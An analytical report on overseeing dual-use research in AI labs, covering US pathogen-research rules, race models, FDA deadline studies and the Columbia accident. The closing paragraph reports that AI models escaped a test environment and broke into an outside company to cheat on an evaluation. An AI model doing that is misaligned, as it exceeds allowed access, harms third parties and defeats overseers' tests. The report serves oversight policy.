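# Reviewing Dual-Use Research in Corporate AI Labs under Competition and Deadlines

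## How universities review hazardous research, and why company labs fall outside

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. A study of how a virus spreads may help health officials prepare for an epidemic but also show someone how to start one. Companies that develop AI now do this kind of research too. For example, a model that finds software flaws is useful both to engineers who fix them and to criminals who use them to break in.

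In the United States, universities send hazardous projects to committees that can require changes or withhold approval before the work begins. This system developed in medicine and biology over roughly fifty years, and it is a natural starting point for a company that wants to review its own research. But its rules are tied to federal funding, so most of them do not apply to private AI labs.

### The H5N1 experiments

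The best-known example of dual-use research is a pair of studies on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made versions in the laboratory that could pass between ferrets, mammals that catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could become a pandemic virus and which mutations to watch for as a warning, but a list of those mutations could also help someone make such a virus.

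Journals published both studies in 2012, after months of argument over whether to leave out the methods. H5N1 researchers had meanwhile voluntarily stopped their experiments. They did not resume until January 2013, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

Critics feared that the virus might escape by accident and that someone might use the papers to make it on purpose. Better containment makes an escape less likely, but it doesn't stop a reader from copying the method. Universities have separate committees for these two problems, and a third to protect people who take part in studies.

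### What each committee protects

An institutional review board (IRB) protects human subjects. It must approve a study before the study begins, and it reviews matters such as consent and the risk to each participant.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) protects laboratory workers and the surrounding community from infection and accidental release. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, sets the committee's duties in its guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The committee reviews the planned containment and stays involved once the work is under way. Under the rules on NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, an institution must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days. It must immediately report any spill that leads to an overt exposure in a level 2 laboratory, or even a potential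 exposure at the two highest containment levels. Institutions must also post the minutes of every IBC meeting held since June 2025 on a public website.

A draft NIH policy would widen this remit to cover toxins, prions and naturally occurring agents that cause human disease, according to the summary of changes that NIH (2026) published in August. Comments closed on October 19, 2026.

A dual-use committee, called an institutional review entity (IRE) in current federal rules, considers what a hostile reader or a thief could do with the results of research. It protects people who may never come near the laboratory, so an experiment with flawless containment can still fail its review. The committee starts work before the researcher applies for a grant and stays involved until publication.

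The IRE is the closest parallel for AI companies, since much of a model's danger lies in what other people do with it. It is also the least settled of these bodies. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) lists IRBs, IBCs and animal research committees as the "three foundational pillars" of institutional oversight. Dual-use review is newer, and successive governments have repeatedly revised it.

### From the Fink report to the 2026 policy

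*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the policy back to 2004, when the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Usually known as the Fink report, it described the dual-use problem and recommended ways to review "experiments of concern." The federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity later helped establish the term "dual use research of concern" (DURC).

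Binding rules came only with the H5N1 dispute. In March 2012 the government ordered federal agencies to review every proposed or ongoing study they funded on any of 15 pathogens and toxins. The list included H5N1, as Akst noted in *Risky Research Review*. A second policy, in September 2014, required federally funded scientists working with the same 15 agents to alert their institutions to potential dual-use problems, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. Guidance in 2017 extended oversight to pathogens that researchers had enhanced in ways that might cause a pandemic.

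In May 2024 the White House merged these layers into one policy. It covered more experiments than before, although University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described it as narrower than a 2023 proposal that had worried many scientists. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump withdrew it that month with Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement.

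NIH stopped work in progress while agencies wrote the replacement. Its June 2025 notice, reproduced on the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page, ended support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for all other such research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, and the dispute is about experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous.

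The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and made public on July 28. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and it differs from them in two ways. Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, whereas the new one, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, starts from the possible consequences of the research. And where the older rules mostly called for extra review, this one prohibits funding outright for a whole category, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The definition turns on seven outcomes:

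- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules;
- disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to drugs and other countermeasures, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
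- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Research counts as DGOF if it seeks, achieves, or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes, and could also result in "significant negative societal consequences." No federal agency may fund it. Research that only might lead to one of the outcomes is "potential DGOF," which an agency may fund after an outside body reviews it and confirms that it is not DGOF. The H5N1 teams set out to make a virus transmissible between mammals, so a federal agency almost certainly could not fund their experiments today.

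### One project under the 2026 procedure

Suppose a university virologist wants a federal grant to study why a flu strain infects some species and not others, and one of the planned experiments might widen the range of animals the strain can infect.

Before applying, the virologist must decide whether the proposal meets the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF and attest to the answer in writing. The university attests that someone has evaluated the proposal, and a designated official certifies that the application is accurate. If the virologist thinks the work may be potential DGOF, the virologist and the university's IRE complete an initial risk-benefit analysis together before the proposal goes to the agency.

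The IRE must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to judge such work, and none of them may have a conflict of interest in the research under review. The government encourages universities to include members of the local community but does not require it. The conflict rule applies only to individual members, a limit that matters for any company thinking of copying it. The university that appoints them still stands to receive the grant, and the investigator helps write the assessment.

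If the agency is seriously considering the proposal, it requests a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. It also sets out safeguards, such as tighter cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and notifying a journal before submitting a manuscript.

The agency then sends both documents to an independent third-party review body, a single federal panel that serves all the funding agencies. Its members are to come from fields including microbiology, law enforcement, cybersecurity and ethics, and the panel must disclose their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The panel advises the funding agency, which makes the decision. The panel should deliver its recommendation within 90 calendar days "to the extent practicable." In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or where research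 is critical to national security, agency heads can request an expedited review, which has a 30-day limit.

If the grant comes through, the IRE checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan and that the plan still fits the risk. It sends any changes to the agency for approval. If the risk grows, the virologist should halt the research and notify the IRE, the university's designated official and the agency. If the work ever looks as though it may meet the definition of DGOF itself, the research must stop immediately and the notice must go out within 24 hours.

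If the virologist had attested at the start that the proposal raised no DGOF concern, it would have gone forward without a risk-benefit assessment or review by the federal panel. Agency staff also read these negative attestations, and the panel may audit a random sample of up to 25% of them each year, but the policy sets no minimum.

The penalties are supposed to make up for that. A researcher who knowingly files a false report that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, or who fails to recognize and report DGOF research, can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years, and so can the institution. Recipients must also agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them under the False Claims Act, so a false attestation may expose them to a fraud claim.

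### Missing guidance and disputed wording

It is unclear how much of this procedure is running yet. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. Counting from July 20, the deadline is either November 17, 2026 or January 16, 2027. NIH adopted the shorter period in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which announced the policy but did not explain how to carry it out. The review panel was due after 90 days, in mid-October.

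Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still listed agency guidance on the policy as something to watch for. The University of New Hampshire's *Federal Research Updates*, with entries into October, includes no such guidance. NIH issued implementation guidance on November 13, but for a separate policy on screening synthetic DNA orders.

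The delay holds up research, because projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until the agency's own requirements are in place. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated.

Scientists have objected mainly to the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls for more than a decade, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive," according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), an extract circulated by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, suspects the policy is meant to chill infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology complained that broadly defined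 categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

When the executive order came out in May 2025, experts called its language vague and overly broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. The 2024 policy had the same problem. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff in Reno, Nevada, to work through that policy for two days. Participants supported its aims but found key terms undefined, and expected two institutions with the same rules to reach different decisions. Some said that the people in charge of applying it "literally don't know how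 to apply this." Participants were invited through professional networks, so they are not a representative sample, but they were the people who would have had to carry out the policy.

A list of 15 agents is easy to apply but misses everything not on it. A definition based on consequences can cover hazards that no list anticipated, but it requires each investigator to forecast the results of the research. The 2026 policy helps by counting an outcome as potential only if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood." This excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely, though specialists could still disagree in good faith about which likelihoods are trivial.

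### Why the rules barely reach AI companies

The policy's definition of a research institution includes corporations and partnerships, so an AI company with an NIH grant for biology would have to set up an IRE, as a university would. An institution that takes federal life-science money must also check its privately funded life-science research against the same definitions and report any potential DGOF work to its main funding agency every year.

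An AI company funded by investment and sales has no federal grant to lose. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent procedures, though not doing so may affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts. This could become a real threat to a company that sells its models to the government, but the policy sets no procedure for denying eligibility and makes no one responsible for doing so.

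The gap is much older than the present AI industry. In 2022 Boston University was criticized for an experiment with a pathogen. Its officials replied that federal rules did not cover the study because the government had not funded it (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*). The 2024 policy gave the government no direct control over private research either, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) pointed out in the New York Times. The practitioners in Reno worried that strict rules for funded work would push research toward places with fewer rules. According to the 2026 policy, stopping DGOF research at all US entities would take new legislation. The policy leaves privately funded work to an interagency group that will "explore" the options.

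Funding only partly explains why company labs fall outside review. Even at a university with federal grants, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves an entity of concern, meaning a foreign country, institution or person on a government list. Researchers can build models and software, and even use them to design new biological agents. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent itself. The policy would therefore permit a company to train a model on genetic sequences if it did no lab work.

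By 2022, the government's biosecurity advisers had already discussed software that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022). The 2026 policy assigns the subject to another interagency group, which will monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also describes an open letter from the previous month, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, and asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Such screening applies when someone tries to turn a design into physical material, so it does not cover research inside the signatories' own companies.

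The older committees do not close this gap in oversight. The duties of institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) are a condition of NIH awards. Institutional review board (IRB) rules apply to federally supported studies of human subjects and trials of medical products, and training a model is usually neither. Outside biology, there is even less oversight. No IBC or institutional review entity (IRE) has a mandate to examine a team's work on a model that writes code for cyberattacks. The review that does exist comes from committees that companies set up and from a few recent laws on AI developers.

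The university model has flaws that a company borrowing it should take into account. Gillum and colleagues cite research in which prominent investigators resisted safety requirements, and other work in which office hierarchies and personal relationships decided whether compliance was real or symbolic. These problems arise even where an outside funder can withdraw funding. The table below compares a university that receives federal life-science funds with a typical AI company that does not.

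| | University | Company AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Source of leverage | Loss of federal grants, for up to five years | The company's own rules and managers, plus whatever law applies to AI developers |
| Unit of work | A proposal with stated aims, named staff and a start date | A model that changes throughout training and later serves many purposes |
| Speed | 90-day target for the federal panel, 30 days if expedited, then yearly checks | No outside timetable for the review; launch plans and rivals set the pace |
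| Secrecy | Public biosafety minutes and yearly public reports from the federal panel, with exceptions for sensitive details; researchers expect to publish | Confidential by default; the company chooses most of what outsiders learn |
| Who gains from approval | The investigator and the university gain a grant and publications; the federal panel has no stake | The company gains revenue and ground on its rivals, and it usually employs the reviewers |

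## How competition and deadlines change review decisions

Competition and deadlines both put pressure on people who review research inside a company. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, the company may lose customers and investment with each week of testing, so managers have a reason to want a shorter review. A deadline limits the time for the review. If the launch is on June 1, the reviewers must answer by then, even if a test on May 28 raises a question that would take a month to settle.

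Competition and deadlines can occur separately. A company may race a rival without setting a launch date, and a government agency with no rivals may have strict deadlines. In AI labs they usually come together, because companies choose launch dates with their rivals in mind. But they need different remedies. An extra month helps reviewers who are short of time, but it does little for them if managers have already decided that a refusal would hurt the company too much.

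### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of competition in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

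Precautions slow a team down. After the race, only the winner's safety level, s, matters. The winning project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity." If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

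The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all n teams have the same safety level and one of them considers a small cut, ε:

- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ.
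- The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway. In those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain from cutting further no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at s = µ/(e × n). If this value is greater than 1, they take full precautions.

### Two labs, with numbers

Take two labs, with µ and e both equal to 1. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and neither causes a disaster, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one lab cuts its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54.

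The cut benefits the first lab, so the other lab makes it too. With both at 0.9, each expects 0.45, less than it started with. But a lab that went back to full precautions alone would do worse, at about 0.41. The cuts continue until both labs reach 0.5, where a further cut would no longer benefit the lab making it and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and three variations, worked out from the paper's formulas.

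| | No lab knows any lab's capability | Each lab knows only its own | Every lab knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs (µ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five labs | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two labs, half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two labs, twice the range of capability (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own carelessness. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

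More surprisingly, information also adds to the danger. A lab that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second lab divided by e. If it were any more careful, the second lab could gain by dropping its own precautions to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That no longer holds, because labs publish benchmark scores and can test one another's released models, although they still keep unreleased ones secret.

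The percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions, including how much speed a lab gains by skipping precautions, so they are not forecasts. In the last row of the table, capability varies twice as much between labs, so skipping precautions is less likely to decide the race, and the 50% risk in the first column disappears. Enmity between labs matters about as much. The model also assumes a single race with one winner and no penalty for recklessness except the disaster itself. Real companies release one model after another, and the company in second place still has customers.

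Reviewers can use the size of the company's lead to anticipate resistance to a test. A three-week test is unlikely to lose the company its lead if the nearest rival is six months behind. If the rival is only two weeks behind, the delay could let it overtake the company, and reviewers should expect managers to push back.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

The race model does not include deadlines. The best evidence on deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs and has no competitors.

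The FDA had no time limits on its drug reviews until Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies began to pay fees that let the agency hire more staff. In return, it had to review priority drugs within six months and others within twelve, a limit that was cut to ten after 1997. If it missed the deadline for more than one drug in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars.

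In March 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline had a 14% chance of later safety problems, compared with 3% for other drugs. The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on a drug label, but said the FDA had missed many too. The revised figures still showed the link, although the rate for other drugs rose to 5%, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

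Three years later, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) analyzed the question more fully, starting with the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen almost twelvefold. No such peak appeared before 1992, and when the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, approvals in the tenth month jumped.

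They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. One possible reason is that the agency settles the wording of a drug's label at the end of a review. In a 2003 government survey, staff complained of a rush to finish labels.

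The FDA's side also disputed this. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the analysis contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. The same three and two co-authors (Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues, 2017) later studied 219 drugs in an internal FDA database. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* found no link between review time windows and later warnings or withdrawals. Only 11 of the drugs had been withdrawn, so a few more or fewer withdrawals could change a result.

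Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017) found the same link when they followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems. But those approved in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate, so a fast review isn't necessarily a careless one. Easy applications probably finish early while hard ones run up to the deadline, so the drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier from the start, however carefully the FDA reviewed them.

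Comparing approvals by calendar date avoids part of this problem, because a drug does not become harder to assess in December. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. No formal target explains this, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia.

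Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reported hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The December drugs did not look more complex than others, and companies had not timed their applications to arrive then. Cohen and colleagues concluded that regulators were rushing to finish pending applications. They suggested spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from busy periods another review before final approval. They noted that they could not measure the benefits to patients. If regulators are generally too strict, some rushed approvals may do more good than harm.

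Reviewers clearly grant more approvals just before a date. It is less certain that this harms safety, but the December results are some evidence that it does. Those results also matter for AI companies because nobody had imposed the dates involved, so a launch target that managers have only mentioned in a meeting might have a similar effect.

### The Columbia accident

NASA's space shuttle managers set themselves a deadline of early 2004 to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this an "artificial requirement" that created intense schedule pressure. In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had hit its wing during launch.

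The original design rules did not allow the space shuttle's external tank to shed debris, but it shed foam anyway, and the shuttles kept returning. Over 113 missions, NASA came to regard falling foam as a maintenance problem. At a review before the flight preceding Columbia's, participants debated whether the foam was "not a safety-of-flight issue" or an "accepted risk." They chose "accepted risk" and cleared the shuttle to fly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to confuse the two terms, and that schedule pressure had at times appeared to cut short engineers' work on the foam.

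According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, schedule pressure made shuttle managers more willing to accept components that performed below specification, on the grounds that earlier flights had survived. An AI company could easily reason the same way about a model that fails a safety test if the previous model also failed it and nothing bad happened.

Harold Gehman, the admiral who chaired the Columbia accident board, said that every manager had denied there was schedule pressure, while workers, "to a person," said there was a lot (quoted in Cowing (2003), *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). An investigation that starts from a disaster can't show how often schedule pressure does no harm. But Gehman's remark is a good reason not to rely on executives to report whether their own deadlines are distorting a review.

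### Pressure inside technology companies

Unlike the FDA, which can refuse to approve a drug, staff who work on AI ethics in technology companies rarely have the power to withhold approval. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who did this work or had done it in the previous three years, including engineers, product managers and researchers.

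Many had set up procedures, such as standard documents, reusable tools and pre-release checks, but had much more trouble changing the products. They depended on support from senior leaders, had no authority over product teams, and clashed with them over features and launch dates. They also found it hard to make a case about harms that had not happened yet.

Staff succeeded when they argued that a change would prepare the company for regulation or improve product quality. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics," because concerns outside these two tend not to lead to action. Much dual-use risk fits neither argument. A model that writes working attack code for a criminal is not defective, and in many places no law requires the company to do anything about it.

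The interviews show how people in these jobs see their work, but not how often a company overrode a sound objection. Managers might describe events differently. But the findings match the earlier research on biosafety offices, in which personal relationships helped determine whether compliance was real.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) makes a broader claim from weaker evidence. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that all four had visible ethics structures with limited influence on decisions. "Ethics suppression" means that oversight formally exists but has little practical effect, whereas in "ethics washing" a company adopts ethical language mainly for its image.

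The distinction is useful, but the study can't show that competition causes the problem. Frimpong chose only companies that faced strong competition and already had documented controversies, so there is no calmer company to compare them with. One researcher did all the coding, using public documents and no interviews. The Google case relies partly on the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the current race. Frimpong also counts Microsoft as an example of the risk despite finding less visible conflict there, which makes it hard to see what evidence would have counted against the theory.

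In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to assess its newest models. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

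City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* repeats one tester's remark: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Some researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously for help with biological weapons. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. That reply didn't address the complaint about how much time testers have to apply those rules.

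All of these accounts go back to one newspaper report with anonymous sources. A shorter test can also be as good as a longer one, because a company can automate its tests and reuse them on the next model. The testers' complaint about thoroughness is more serious than the number of days. If they are right, competition created a deadline that reduced what the reviewers could find out.

### Can competition reward caution?

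Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also push companies toward responsible practices, which he calls a "race to the top." When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

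Amodei's mechanism would change the result of the race model even if it offset only part of the speed that a lab loses through precautions. Suppose that recruits and customers made up for half of that loss. The model has no such term, but it is easy to add, and in the two-lab example where neither lab's capability is known, both labs would then choose full safety. The risk of disaster would fall from 50% to zero.

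The race to the top may not be that strong. Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real." He thinks the race to the top works best when a responsible company leads, but a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Recruits and customers can reward a lab for careful review only if they can see it. They can read a published safety policy, but they usually can't tell whether reviewers had four days or four weeks. The ethics staff in the interview study were good at producing visible procedures and much less able to change products. Employees can sometimes expose a weak review, as OpenAI's testers did, so recruits may push labs toward caution more than customers do. The people harmed by dual-use research are often neither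 recruits nor customers, and some customers may want the capability that worries the reviewers.

Reputation is also a slow check on bad decisions. Everyone notices when a regulator misses a deadline, but in the study by Downing and colleagues, the typical first safety problem appeared 4.2 years after approval. A missed AI launch is just as obvious, while nobody may ever trace a crime to a particular model. Amodei no longer relies on reputation alone, and in the same essay he asks for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit the pace of development.

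### How pressure reaches a review

Managers rarely need to overrule reviewers openly to get a different result. There are five main routes:

- Narrower scope. Managers can describe a new model as a small update, or submit the model for review without the tools that make it dangerous. After foam fell from a shuttle's tank in October 2002, NASA recorded the problem as an "action" and not as an "in-flight anomaly." Its rules therefore did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's pre-launch review, and the documents from that review don't mention it.
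- Less testing time. If training finishes three weeks late and the launch date stays the same, testing loses three weeks. Nobody has to decide that safety matters less.
- Weaker reviewers. A company can stop consulting outside experts, or choose reviewers who report to the head of the product. Carpenter and colleagues found that after the FDA's deadlines began, new drugs were less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers.
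- Softer thresholds. Managers can raise the level of danger that counts as unacceptable or, like NASA, relabel a known hazard as an accepted risk. AI companies can also revise their own safety frameworks.
- Ignored decisions. The reviewers object and the company launches anyway, or it agrees to their conditions and never carries them out. This is the easiest route to detect afterwards, provided that the reviewers put their decision in writing. The other four can all end in a signed approval that looks no different from a sound one.

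## Deciding which work must be reviewed

A company decides which projects its reviewers see by setting triggers, which are stated conditions that make review compulsory. If the triggers are too narrow, hazardous work goes ahead unreviewed, but if they are too broad, it waits in a queue behind harmless projects.

### A list or a test of consequences

A company can list hazardous topics, or it can ask of each project whether serious harm is a likely result.

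A list is quick to check but misses new hazards, as the old pathogen lists did. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that a list can also make people less watchful for new hazards. They recommend testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as designing a more transmissible virus, rather than for knowledge of particular pathogens. Modern biotechnology often moves parts of one organism into another, so a dangerous result may not involve any organism on the list.

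*Dual-use decision making* quotes a common rule for judging a project by its consequences, which involves multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. If a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that would harm 10,000 people, the expected number of people harmed is ten. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected number is one, and hardly anyone could tell those two probabilities apart in advance.

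The test also fails if researchers never think about misuse. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 life scientists at a leading US university about the risks of their work. Most non-faculty respondents had never or almost never considered that someone might deliberately misuse their lab's materials or results. Only one in 24 thought about deliberate misuse as often as they believed a typical scientist should. About 70% had received training on lab accidents, but only 13% on deliberate misuse. Most worked with low-risk organisms, so some may have had little to consider. But a company can't assume that its engineers think about misuse any more than these scientists did.

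Broad definitions also cause false alarms. According to Reason (2025), the 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public, and even critics of gain-of-function research objected.

It is probably best for a company to list the work that must be reviewed, based on its likely consequences, and give researchers that list. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue for objective rules that leave little room for local judgment. They criticize older US policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated." A company could also ask researchers one open question about hazards the list omits, and update the list whenever an answer identifies a new one.

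### DURC categories for language models

In biology, the usual starting point is the seven kinds of experiment that US advisers identified in 2007 as dual-use research of concern (DURC). *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) rewrites all seven for language models. The table summarizes those versions, and the right-hand column, added for this report, turns each category into a question about a single project.

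| Category in biology | Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version | A question about one project |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Models can produce persuasive disinformation and deepfakes, and strengthen cyberattacks | Does the project make a model better at a specific kind of attack? |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Models have outpaced countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking tools | Does it weaken a safeguard, or show others how to? |
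| Resists treatment or evades detection | Models behave in ways that are hard to predict or detect | Does it make harmful actions harder for a monitor to notice? |
| Spreads more easily | Models can disguise malicious code, and produce harmful text faster than people can control it | Does it let an attacker reach more targets with less work? |
| Changes which hosts an agent infects | Models are cheap, so more people can misuse them | Does it let a novice do something that now takes an expert? |
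| Makes a population more susceptible | Societies come to rely on models | Does it give a model control of a system that many people depend on? |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models can develop new abilities that cause new kinds of harm | Does it seek a dangerous ability that no model has, or restore one that the company removed? |

The middle column describes language models in general, so a reviewer could not use it to sort projects. A team improving a model's grammar would meet the criteria as easily as a team training one to write attack code. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this and conclude that research on language models as a whole can count as DURC, though they don't want to prohibit it. They see the label partly as a way to make politicians and the public take the technology seriously. It might do that, but a company needs to know which 20 of its projects to examine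 first.

They also point out that earlier DURC guidance had little effect on biologists because they had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible." The narrower questions in the table largely avoid this problem, though two reviewers could still disagree about what counts as a safeguard or an expert.

### What a company can review

A university committee usually reviews a proposal, but an AI company could review at least seven different things. What reviewers can change depends on which one they review.

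| Object of review | Example of a hazard | What reviewers can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | A plan to find out whether a model can design a toxin | Whether to ask it, and how |
| Dataset | Measurements that link viral mutations to transmissibility | What to collect and who may use it |
| Training run | A model that practices breaking into software | The training data, the tasks and the security around the model |
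| Evaluation that elicits dangerous ability | A model attacking a test network with its safeguards off | Isolation, monitoring and access to the results |
| Paper | A method for removing safeguards | The detail and the timing |
| Internal deployment | An AI agent that can edit the company's own code | Its permissions and supervision |
| Product | A model that criminals can use | Safeguards, access and whether to release it |

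A rule that applies only to product launches would miss most of these. Gioino (2026) recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'* how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype "not intended for release," so a launch review would not have examined it.

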